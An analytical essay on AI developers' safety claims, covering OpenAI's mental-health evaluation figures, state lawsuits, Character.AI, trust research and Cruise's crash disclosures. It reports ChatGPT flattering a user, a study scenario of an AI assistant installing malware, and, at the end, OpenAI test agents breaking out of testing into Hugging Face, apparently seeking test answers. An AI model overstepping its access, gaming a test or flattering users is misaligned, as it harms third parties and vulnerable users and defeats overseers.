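The way OpenAI built the tests probably favours the newer model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built them around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Another model that was no better overall would tend to score higher on such a test because it would make its mistakes on different cases. This may account for part of the jump from 27% to 92%. OpenAI also used the same definitions of good behaviour to train the model and to grade it, so a high score shows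 that the training achieved its aim. None of the figures measures what happened to users afterwards, so they don't show whether people in crisis were better off.

The clinicians' ratings, a partial check on the automated scores, show a smaller improvement. On psychosis and mania, the automated failure rate fell from 73% to 8%, a cut of 89%, while clinicians saw a cut of 39%. One would expect the clinicians to have found the larger cut, because they were comparing the new model with GPT-4o, and OpenAI had said in August that GPT-5 already gave over 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. The gap is a reason to rely more on the 39%, but it doesn't prove that the automated grading was faulty, since the two groups of conversations may have differed in difficulty. The clinicians' ratings are also uncertain, because they agreed with each other on whether a reply was acceptable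 only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips.

OpenAI did return to the weakness it had admitted in August, estimating that its latest models kept "over 95% reliability" in a new set of long conversations, again chosen for their difficulty. The announcement doesn't define reliability. If it means the share of conversations that go well throughout, nearly one in 20 of these hard cases could still go wrong.

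Later statements are even harder to compare. In a 2026 update, OpenAI reported that safe-response performance in suicide and self-harm cases had improved by 39% on GPT-5.5 Instant after it began giving the model short summaries of earlier safety-relevant messages. A score of 91% cannot rise by 39%, so this must be a different test or a different kind of percentage. OpenAI added that recognising risk that emerges only over time remains "a difficult, long-term challenge". OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* makes a similar point about long conversations and says the company has "strengthened" how ChatGPT notices warning signs in them. That word has no number beside it, so readers can't tell whether the gain was small or large.

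### Steven Adler's demand for proof

Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at OpenAI, responded to the October figures the next day in The New York Times. Two weeks earlier, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced that the company had mitigated serious mental health problems and would relax some of ChatGPT's restrictions. Adler argued that the public deserved more than the company's word. He wanted OpenAI to prove its claim by showing how the rates had changed over time, and to keep publishing them regularly.

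Adler had already closely examined the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian man whom ChatGPT had encouraged over several weeks to believe he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. Florida's lawyers report that Adler reviewed the chat logs and found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of their communications and flattered him in 91%.

Adler's demand is reasonable, but the October announcement only partly met it. OpenAI warned that its methods were still changing, so future measurements might not be comparable with past ones. The warning was honest, but a company that changes its definitions with every report can announce improvements indefinitely. Scoring the same sample of conversations with both the old and new methods would largely solve this problem.

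### Florida's lawsuit

On 1 June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's CEO, Sam Altman, personally. Fortune's *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT* (2026) reports the central allegation, that OpenAI knowingly released and aggressively marketed ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. The complaint contains allegations, not court findings.

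Florida accuses OpenAI of "falsely assuring the public that ChatGPT is safe to use". The claims it objects to include a statement on OpenAI's website that safety "is thus core to our mission", advertising that presented ChatGPT as safe for teenagers, and Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". The state also says OpenAI's advertisements failed to disclose that ChatGPT can be wrong.

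The line about OpenAI's mission will be hard to prove false because it describes a priority rather than making a testable claim. Altman's line may have affected users more, although it seems to have little to do with safety. Someone who believes she is consulting a team of experts has less reason to check what the chatbot tells her about medicines. Florida cites the death of Sam Nelson, a Texas teenager whose parents allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine two drugs.

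Florida also alleges that OpenAI misrepresented its testing. According to the state, OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o in 2024 to beat Google and cut months of testing to one week, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. This may be the strongest part of the deception case, because a court can compare what a company said about its testing with what it did. However, much of the evidence concerns OpenAI's preparedness team, which evaluates catastrophic risks. A rushed review by that team would be a serious failing, but it wouldn't by itself show that OpenAI also rushed its tests for self-harm.

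Frequent updates also complicate the case. Florida links Raine's death to OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI made that admission on 29 April 2025 about an update it had released the week before, after Raine had died. He may well have been talking to an excessively agreeable model, but the admission concerns a later version than the one he used.

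In late September, Florida attorney general James Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction against OpenAI. He said the company had admitted that it couldn't regulate its own technology (Perry, 2026, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI*).

### Eight more states and OpenAI's reply

Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October 2026, each in its own courts. *Defective Products* (Kampmark, 2026) quotes Arizona's complaint and lists the claims that the states call deceptive, including ChatGPT's "13+" rating in Apple's App Store, the message that it was "safe by default" for teenagers, and the assertion that it placed limits on "risky or unsafe requests".

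The phrase "safe by default" is ambiguous in the way standards writers warn about. OpenAI could defend it as meaning that a teenager's account starts with the protective settings on, which anyone can check, but a parent is more likely to read it as a promise that her child will be safe.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading" protections for different ages. It added, "While no system can be perfect, we'll continue to work with experts", and pointed to parental controls and break reminders. Newsroom America reported the statement in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

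No system can be perfect, and engineers ordinarily accept that some residual risk always remains. This admission would have been more useful in the advertisements. The states also don't need to rely on a standard of perfection, since a product can be far from perfect and still match its description. "Industry-leading" compares ChatGPT with other chatbots, which may also handle these conversations badly.

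*Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. But the weakness OpenAI acknowledged in its safeguards concerned long conversations, and an average gives very little information about the few teenagers who have them. If 99 teenagers each spend ten minutes a day and one spends six hours, the average is still under 14 minutes.

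OpenAI had introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the alleged incidents may predate it. The states replied that the current version may be no less dangerous. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for children, said in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended. (California sued in November, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports, mainly over the testing of experimental models.)

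### A dangerous product or a false description

The lawsuits allege both that ChatGPT was dangerous and that OpenAI misdescribed it. Florida sometimes makes the two claims together, alleging that OpenAI offered a product that "promotes self-harm to users while falsely representing its safety". The claims need different evidence, and either could be true without the other. For example, a company could release a hazardous chatbot with blunt and accurate warnings, or sell a fairly safe one with a made-up failure rate.

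Chat logs, failure rates and any safer design the company could have used are evidence that a chatbot is dangerous. To show that the company misdescribed it, a state needs evidence of what the company said, what it knew at the time and what ordinary people took its statements to mean. Newsroom America expects OpenAI to argue that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened ChatGPT. That is a serious answer to the claim that ChatGPT caused their deaths, but it has no bearing on whether OpenAI's advertising was accurate. New protections help to show that ChatGPT is safer now, but they don't change whether OpenAI's older statements were true.

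The October suits rest mainly on consumer protection law, so their outcome may depend largely on whether judges and juries think OpenAI told the truth. The states can draw on a recent success in New Mexico, where a jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew they weren't.

The claim that ChatGPT sometimes failed dangerously is well supported by public evidence, because OpenAI itself acknowledged that its safeguards could break down. Nobody outside the company knows how often this happened. The deception claim is less certain. It is weak when it targets slogans about OpenAI's mission, but it would be much stronger if internal documents showed that the company knew its safeguards could fail in long conversations while it was reassuring parents.

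### Character.AI

Character.AI, whose users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, faced similar accusations earlier. Megan Garcia sued the company in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. She alleged that it had offered children a dangerous and addictive product without adequate protection.

The company had told users in every chat that what the characters said was made up. After Garcia sued, it announced a revised disclaimer, a notification after an hour of use and changes intended to reduce minors' exposure to sensitive content. In 2025 it began offering parents a weekly summary of how long their children used the service and which characters they talked to. The summary did not include the content of the conversations.

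Most teenagers can tell that a character is fictional without being reminded. People grieve for characters in novels, and a lonely 14-year-old can know that a chatbot isn't real and still depend on it. The summary for parents was also limited, since a parent could learn from it that her son spent two hours a day with a character and still not know that he had told it he wanted to die.

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s having open-ended chats with its characters by 25 November. This went much further than another disclaimer because it removed the activity that had caused concern. But the ban works only if the company can tell who is under 18. OpenAI chose to keep teenagers on ChatGPT and add protections, so it needs more evidence that its approach protects them.

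Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury decided whether its product was dangerous or its assurances were false. Kentucky sued the company the same month. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* described the complaint as a template that other states could adapt to their own consumer protection and privacy laws.

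Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, two days before the eight states sued OpenAI. The earlier lawsuits and the loss of open-ended chat for teenagers may each have contributed, but start-ups with high computing costs also fail for ordinary commercial reasons. The order of events doesn't establish that the company's safety claims caused the bankruptcy.

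## How trust and blame change when a system described as safe fails

Nobody can observe how the public would have reacted to the deaths linked to ChatGPT and Character.AI if the companies had said less about safety. Researchers can help estimate the effect of such claims by describing the same system differently to different groups, then showing every group the same failure. Very few have done this with AI, so most of the evidence comes from studies of related questions.

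### The expectation mechanism

The usual argument is that a safety claim raises people's expectations, which a failure then contradicts. People think less of the system and, if the claim now looks dishonest, of whoever made it.

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) presents a model of how drivers come to trust automated cars. Before using a car, a driver forms expectations from whatever information she has, including advertising. On the road, she keeps comparing the car's behaviour with those expectations and adjusts her trust. Many people also expect machines to work almost flawlessly, so a failure can disappoint even a driver who has never seen an advertisement.

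Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, a failure can reduce trust in a company's honesty more when the company has claimed a lower risk. Suppose a passenger is 80% sure that a robotaxi company describes its safety honestly. The company says that only one trip in a million goes badly wrong, but one goes wrong within the first 1,000 trips. The chance of this was about 0.1% if the claim is true and 63% if the real rate is one in 1,000, so her confidence in the company's honesty should drop from 80% to under 1%. If the company had instead said one trip in 1,000, and she suspected that the real rate was one in 100, the same failure would lower her confidence only to about 72%.

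A harsh reaction to a broken promise can therefore be rational. A strong safety claim is also much less risky for a company when it is true, because a company whose system fails once in a million trips will rarely have to explain an early failure.

But a strong reputation might protect a company. A passenger who began 99.99% sure of its honesty would still be about 94% sure after the same failure, and would blame bad luck. If confident claims build that kind of reputation, they could soften the reaction to a first incident, so the argument for modest claims needs testing.

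In *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2017) expected the public to overreact to crashes. Every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, while none of the other 40,200 US road deaths that year got such attention. Vivid coverage makes a risk feel larger, and people lose faith in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes a comparable mistake. They wrote that the vehicles are "better portrayed as being perfected, not as being perfect", and recommended that companies prepare the public for accidents while still emphasising the cars' advantages over human drivers.

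The commentary argued for this advice without testing it. The advice is a sensible warning against absolute claims, but "being perfected" is also a safety claim, because it suggests that each version is safer than the last. That isn't always true. Waymo's August 2025 software release made its cars worse around school buses. The commentary also suggests that politicians might offer "fear placebos", cheap and visible gestures that calm the public. Such a gesture could make people's beliefs more accurate if they overestimate the risk, but it could backfire if they take it for a real safeguard and later learn that it did nothing.

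In *AV Industry's Safety-First Motto Invites Pushback, Backfire*, the journalist Junko Yoshida makes a similar argument about the slogan "Safety First", which she says driverless car companies repeat after mishaps instead of explaining them. This is also opinion, though Yoshida has put such questions to the companies.

### A confident claim about a vaccine

The closest experiment is about vaccines and appears in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (2022). In November 2020, before most people knew how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues asked 328 UK adults to imagine a government health representative announcing a vaccine on the news.

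Participants heard one of two statements, chosen at random. In the certain version, the representative confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and said that it would significantly reduce infections and allow restrictions to end. In the uncertain version, he said that it was between 50% and 70% effective, explained that the data did not allow a more precise estimate, and added that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. All participants then read that, a week later, the most reliable research put the figure closer to 40%.

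Both groups lost trust in the representative, but the certain group lost 0.34 standard deviations more (95% interval 0.12 to 0.56). The certain group's willingness to get vaccinated also fell by 0.34 standard deviations more, with the same interval. With a difference of this size, a randomly chosen person from the certain group would lose more trust than a randomly chosen person from the uncertain group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the wording made no difference.

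The bad news therefore affected trust more than the wording did. The published test statistics imply that trust fell by roughly 0.93 standard deviations in the certain group and 0.58 in the uncertain group, so admitting uncertainty prevented a little over a third of the loss.

Batteux and colleagues had expected the uncertain statement to make people less trusting and less keen on the vaccine before the bad news arrived, but the two groups started out about equal on both. An earlier study did find such an effect, using vaguer statements such as "we are not sure exactly how effective it will be". Giving a range and a reason for it may have prevented the effect in Batteux's study, although neither study tested that directly.

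Another result suggests that people revise their view of the product as well as the speaker. Although everyone read the same 40% figure, the certain group afterwards rated the vaccine less effective than the uncertain group did. The difference was small (0.22 standard deviations) and barely reached statistical significance. If the difference is real, a discredited claim can make people think worse of a product than the new evidence alone would.

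The experiment can't show which part of the wording helped, because the statements differed in the range, the explanation and the promise about restrictions. The new figure was also 20 points below the certain estimate but only 10 points below the bottom of the uncertain range, so the uncertain speaker was less wrong. Some of the benefit may come from that rather than from candour.

The studies Batteux and colleagues cite from other fields mostly agree. After a terrorist attack, people found intelligence forecasters more credible and less blameworthy if they had expressed uncertainty. Investors had less trust in forecasters who had ignored uncertainty and turned out to be wrong, but they didn't pull out of the investment. In geology, researchers found no difference between certain and uncertain forecasts after an unlikely event. False certainty seems to damage a speaker's credibility fairly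 often, but not always, and people can lose trust in the speaker without giving up the product.

Like AI systems, vaccines work only some of the time, and most people rely on an expert's description of them because they can't check for themselves. But the speaker in this experiment was a government representative, whereas an AI developer profits from being believed. The contradicting evidence was a research figure, with no victim or frightening video. People also decide about a vaccine only once or twice, while they may use a chatbot every day and learn from each conversation. The experiment is decent evidence that false certainty would also make reactions to an AI failure worse, but weak evidence of how much worse.

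### Warning drivers beforehand

Kraus and his colleagues tested something closer to AI, using a driving simulator at Ulm University. In their second study, 47 people rode in a simulated automated car on a motorway while playing a game on a tablet. For about half of them, the car malfunctioned partway through, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

The researchers told some participants beforehand that large reflective surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger an emergency stop. These participants had also practised an emergency stop. The others knew only that the car would enter a safe mode if it malfunctioned. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7. The table also includes the group from the first study whose car malfunctioned, because they had practised a malfunction without hearing why it happened.

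| Group whose car malfunctioned | Trust before | Just after | After more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second study, no warning | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second study, explanation and practice | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| First study, practice without explanation | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |

Trust dipped and then recovered in the group that got no warning, but barely changed in the group that got one. As in the vaccine experiment, disclosing the risk did not clearly lower trust at the start, since before the main drive people who knew about the malfunctions trusted the car about as much as those who didn't (5.19 and 5.33, a difference that could easily be due to chance).

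The first study suggests that the explanation helped more than the practice, since practice alone didn't prevent a dip. This is only weak evidence, because the two studies used different tasks and participants.

The evidence for the warning itself is also thin. The two groups in the second study had only 11 and 12 people. Kraus et al. found a statistically significant dip in one group but not the other, but they didn't test whether the dips differed, and with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. The malfunction was also mild. A driver warned that her car may stop on the hard shoulder might forgive the stop but still be furious if the car hits someone.

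### Does trust recover anyway?

If trust soon returns even when people were not warned about a system's limits, an earlier claim may matter less than the expectation mechanism suggests. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) tested a more alarming failure. They told forty people nothing about the limits of a simulated automated car. On each person's third drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds.

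Trust fell immediately, by about 31% on average when the failures came early in the drive and 35% when they came late, but the difference was not significant. For comparison, the mild malfunction at Ulm lowered trust by about 8% in the group without a warning. Among the 20 drivers whose car failed early, trust recovered fully before the end of the drive, which lasted about 15 minutes. These drivers watched the road more closely during the failures and soon went back to watching videos.

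These drivers recovered their trust by watching the car drive well. Someone who only reads about a robotaxi crash doesn't get that experience, and neither does a driver who switches the system off for good. Ebinger and colleagues also hadn't told their drivers anything that the failure could contradict, so the drivers had no reason to feel deceived. The recovery therefore doesn't show that companies can say what they like and expect trust to return.

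Full recovery of trust is not always desirable either. A driver whose car has swerved out of its lane twice in fifteen minutes has good reason to keep watching it. If she soon trusts it as much as before, a safety engineer would call that overreliance, though a company may see it as restored confidence.

The reaction also depends on whether people notice the failure. In another simulator study, *Under pressure*, a ransomware message on the car's screen lowered trust more than turn signals that silently stopped working.

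### When the system itself sounds certain

Trust recovered much less in an experiment with a question-answering system. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) showed people 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct.

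One group saw AI confidence figures that were a useful guide throughout. Another group saw ten normal questions, then five wrong answers that the AI gave with 70% to 100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions. The first group bet about 7 cents on average and the second about 5. People in the second group also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their bets were still low in the last 20 questions, so the long run of normal questions had not restored their trust.

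A single confidently wrong answer had no clear effect on later bets. Three such answers lowered the bets by 0.8 cents and five lowered them by 1.4 cents, but seven or nine lowered them no further.

The second group saw more wrong answers as well as false confidence, so errors alone might explain the drop. The researchers had no group that saw five wrong answers with low confidence, which would have separated the two effects. But they did test the reverse case, in which the AI gave five right answers in a row with low confidence. Those participants saw fewer errors than usual, yet their winnings then grew by only 4.2 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents for people who saw only normal questions. This suggests that a mismatch between stated confidence and results does some harm by itself. False confidence did slightly more harm, slowing growth to 4.0 cents per question.

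The bets are an imperfect measure of trust. Someone can bet low because she distrusts the AI, or only because she no longer knows how to read its confidence figures. The figures also came from the system, and people may be either more or less forgiving of a machine's miscalculated percentage than of a company's false advertisement. Still, this is the most direct evidence that people who learn an AI's assurances are unreliable remain cautious even after the assurances become reliable again.

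### Who gets the blame

Losing trust in a system is different from blaming its maker. After a crash or a bad decision, people divide blame among the developer, the user, and sometimes the victim or the machine.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to rate blame in stories where a car kills a pedestrian. Some cars had two drivers, a human and a machine, one driving while the other could override. When the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian, people blamed the second driver, regardless of whether it was the human or the machine.

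In other stories the main driver failed to avoid the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both had made a mistake, but people blamed the machine less than the human, by about 17 points in the first study and 13 in the second. A machine driving alone got an average rating of 76, but a machine that made the same mistake under human supervision got 60. The effect disappeared in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

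Many driver assistance crashes fit the second pattern, because both the system and the person supervising it miss something. The Florida crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon was one, and the jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility. That split is consistent with the experiment's result, though one verdict can't confirm it.

If this pattern is general, it helps companies that overclaim. A name that suggests full automation can make a driver less attentive, and when she misses a hazard, people will put much of the blame on her. They might blame her less and the company more if they knew its marketing had misled her. Lawyers for crash victims argue as if this were true, but Awad and colleagues didn't test it.

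*Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared reactions to accidents that were identical except for whether a human or a self-driving car was driving. In five of six scenarios, people blamed the self-driving car more and trusted it less. The pattern reversed sharply in the sixth, and a follow-up experiment linked the reversal to how easily a human driver could have foreseen the incident. The study's explanation is that people assign blame according to what they believe machines and humans can each do. This gives some reason to expect that marketing that inflates those beliefs would increase blame after a failure, although the experiments did not test marketing.

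*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies, with 1,153 participants, of how people assign blame when AI makes decisions about people. Participants blamed both developers and users heavily. A simple explanation from the system of why it had made its decision had no effect on blame, but a plainly discriminatory explanation increased blame for developers and users. How much participants blamed the machine depended mostly on whether they thought it made sense to blame a machine at all.

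A court can't legally hold a machine liable, so any blame people assign to it has to go elsewhere. In an experiment on where it goes, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 199 US adults, acting as mock jurors, stories in which generative AI contributed to harm, such as a faked kidnapping or the deletion of business data. Participants divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. The researchers then told all participants that an AI can't legally bear fault and asked them to divide it again.

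Whether blame then "leaks" to victims and users depends on the baseline. Three participants gave identical first answers to a story about a leaked manuscript, and their second answers show the possibilities:

| | Victim | Company | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Second answer: company takes all of the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
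| Second answer: everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Second answer: victim and user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

If the company should take on all of the AI's blame, as an employer does for an employee, blame leaked to victims and users in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI. If a proportional increase in everyone else's blame counts as neutral, it leaked in only 27%. The lower figure is better evidence that people actively shift blame towards victims and users, since someone who merely rescales her numbers hasn't changed her mind about anyone. Even 27% may be somewhat high, because people rarely give exactly the same numbers twice and the study had no comparison group that wasn't told the legal rule.

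These results matter for safety claims because a company can encourage people to think of its product as an independent agent. Nguyen and colleagues quote one participant who put most of the blame on the AI for deleting files without checking with anyone, and none on the company that deployed it. They didn't vary how the company had described its product, though, so we can still only guess whether such descriptions shift blame away from companies.

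### Damage to other companies' systems

An AI failure can also change what people think of uninvolved systems. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had people read about a human or AI assistant at work that deliberately installed malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. These readers gave worse moral ratings to both the assistant and its whole group (humans or AIs) than did people who read about an assistant doing its job normally.

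In the first study, with about 720 participants, one chatbot's misconduct lowered ratings of chatbot assistants in general, and one human assistant's misconduct lowered ratings of human assistants in general, with no significant difference between the two effects. In the second study, with 684 participants, the researchers gave the assistant a name and asked about much broader groups. One AI's misconduct still lowered ratings of AIs in general, but one human's misconduct no longer lowered ratings of humans in general.

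A scheming office assistant is very different from a car that fails to detect a pedestrian, and moral ratings aren't the same as trust in a product's safety. Manoli and colleagues describe earlier work on something closer to an ordinary failure. In 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people, Longoni and co-authors found that when an AI made a wrong decision in a government welfare programme, people generalised the failure to other AIs more than they generalised a human official's failure to other officials.

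Lost trust also spreads between tasks within one system. When Dhuliawala and his colleagues made their simulated AI confidently wrong about only mathematics or only trivia, bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected kind of question and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other kind.

Losing trust in other AI systems after one fails can be reasonable, since many products run on the same few models and may share their flaws. It is unfair when one robotaxi company's crash counts against a rival whose cars run different software. Either way, a company that describes its risks carefully can still lose trust when a competitor's system fails. If overclaiming makes reactions to a failure worse, the company that overclaims won't bear all the damage, which weakens its incentive to stop.

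### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have varied a developer's safety claim and then measured how people react to a real AI incident. The vaccine experiment varied a claim, but not one about AI. The Ulm study varied a warning about a simulated car, and the AAA experiment varied a car system's name and presentation to see how people would drive.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the way AI is described changes whom people hold responsible for harm. In the study, 815 people read articles about AI that either did or didn't use human-like language, such as saying that models "think". Before and after reading, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for short hypothetical harms. The human-like language made no substantial difference to these rankings, or to opinions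 about safety testing. A separate set of articles that explicitly warned of AI's dangers did shift people's views. Subtle wording may therefore matter less than critics of AI marketing assume, while a direct statement about risk can matter quite a lot. The study didn't test what happens when a system described as safe fails, because human-like language isn't a safety claim and the hypothetical harms didn't contradict anything in the articles.

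The vaccine, intelligence and investment studies suggest that overclaiming makes the reaction to a failure worse, and their reasoning applies to AI, so the same is fairly likely to be true of AI failures. The effect is probably smaller than that of the incident itself, as it was with the vaccine. Nobody has measured it for a death or serious injury, where anger at the harm might outweigh any difference in wording or make a broken promise seem unforgivable.

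The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show people an absolute safety claim, a calibrated one or none from the same developer, followed by the same account of a real but little-known incident. They would need to ask separately about the system, the company's honesty, blame and rival products, because the evidence so far suggests that attitudes to these can change independently. Comparing reactions to famous incidents can't replace this experiment, because those incidents differed in severity and in how much the companies told the public afterwards.

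## What developers disclose after an incident: Cruise, OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer's account of an incident is also a safety claim, because people use it to judge whether the incident could happen again. The developer can overclaim in the same ways as in an advertisement, most easily by omission, since it often holds nearly all the evidence for the first few days. The robotaxi company Cruise had to give such an account in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic had to in 2026. In each case, it helps to ask what the company had promised, what its staff knew and when, whom they told, and what happened next.

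### Cruise

Cruise, about 79% owned by General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in June 2022. In summer 2023 it ran full-page newspaper advertisements under the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". The headline implied a comparison with Cruise's own cars but made no claim about them. The company's record with pedestrians was good at that point. Its cars drove more than five million miles before a crash injured a pedestrian, although by the rule of three that record is still compatible with an injury rate as high as one every 1.7 million miles.

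On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco, threw her into the path of a Cruise car, and fled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. Its software didn't detect that she was underneath, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials. The firm collected more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting report with California's utilities commission.

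The first news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan's part, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the coverage. Shortly after midnight, the press team drafted a line for reporters stating that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". This was false, but Quinn Emanuel concluded that the people who drafted it didn't know that yet.

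At 3:45 a.m. a director posted in Cruise's emergency channel that the car had moved with the woman beneath it. By the morning, senior leaders had discussed the dragging and more than 100 employees had heard about it, including some who were about to brief officials. Cruise still did not correct what it had told reporters and kept giving them an incomplete account, with a video that stopped just before its own car reached the woman.

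Cruise's statement began as an honest mistake and became an overclaim within hours, though its wording hadn't changed. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith quotes Cruise's head of communications at the time, who said the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Smith answers that Cruise had already shared something. A company can reasonably say nothing while it investigates, but once it has made a statement, it must correct that statement if it turns out to be wrong.

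At its briefings for officials on 3 October, Cruise planned to play a 45-second video that did show the dragging, and to let the "video speak for itself". Its staff assumed that officials would notice the dragging and ask about it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging.

The plan would have been bad even with a perfect connection. The video showed nine camera views at once, and the dragging was visible in one of them. An official who had just heard that a hit-and-run driver caused the crash had little reason to watch that view.

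Some officials did get a full account. Cruise employees say they discussed the dragging with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments the same day. The company also sent NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, a copy of the video within hours of briefing the agency.

### Poor judgement or intent

In January 2024 Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found that the evidence so far did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators.

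In November 2024, however, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Prosecutors can revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement's terms within three years.

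The finding and the admission mostly concern different acts, so they conflict less than they appear to. Quinn Emanuel gave most weight to the briefings, where Cruise tried to play the full video. The criminal charge concerned a written report that Cruise sent to NHTSA that afternoon. NHTSA required the report to describe events before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. It did so again in a second report ten days after the crash. A bad internet connection can't explain omissions from written reports. Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report, but Smith points out that it did so at the urging of General Motors.

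However, Cruise sent the same agency a video of the dragging on the same day as the false report, which would be strange if the company was determined to conceal it. Staff may have wanted to be able to say they had disclosed the dragging while drawing as little attention to it as possible.

Both documents are limited as evidence of intent. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise and its owner, did not interview the regulators, and could not establish for certain which video California's DMV had seen. A company that signs a deferred prosecution agreement has its own reasons for accepting a charge, and no jury tested the charge against Cruise. But the admission deserves more weight on the written report, because it dealt with that report directly and went against Cruise's interest. Smith finds it simpler to judge what Cruise told the public. He thinks Cruise misled them, and that at some point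 this became intentional, whatever happened in the meetings with officials.

### What the crash caused and what the omission caused

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023. NHTSA opened an investigation, and Cruise recalled its cars to change their software. The company paused its driverless service, replaced its senior management and dismissed nearly a quarter of its staff. In 2024 California's utilities commission fined it $112,500 and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, in addition to the $500,000 in the criminal case. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

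Cruise paid three fines, about $2.1 million in all, for failures in how it reported the crash. Candid reporting would have avoided the fines, but the recall would still have been necessary because it dealt with the software.

The suspension probably cost Cruise far more than the fines, and it is harder to attribute to one cause. The DMV objected both to the safety of the cars and to what Cruise had left out. It let Cruise keep operating for three weeks and, by its own account, learned of the dragging only from another agency, which suggests that the omission mattered. But the DMV was also learning for the first time how badly the car had behaved. If Cruise had explained on 3 October that its car had dragged a woman along the street because it couldn't tell she was there, the DMV might have suspended the permit on 4 October. The timing therefore doesn't establish Quinn Emanuel's claim that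 the suspension was the direct result of a "self-inflicted wound".

General Motors' decision to close the business is even less connected to the incident. The company cited cost and competition, and it might have closed the business even if the Nissan had never hit anyone.

Smith also objects to talk of Cruise "rebuilding" trust, because it assumes that Cruise had earned trust before. He worries that "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" has become shorthand for the crash. That sentence is true, but it is as incomplete as Cruise's first statement because it leaves out the human driver who hit her and fled.

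### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. (An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself.) An unreleased research prototype was responsible for most of the activity. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already publicly available (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026), but OpenAI was running it without the safeguards in the customer version.

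OpenAI had deliberately turned off the safeguards because the test measured how well the models could attack computer systems, and refusals would reveal little about that ability. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models seemed to be looking for the answers to the test.

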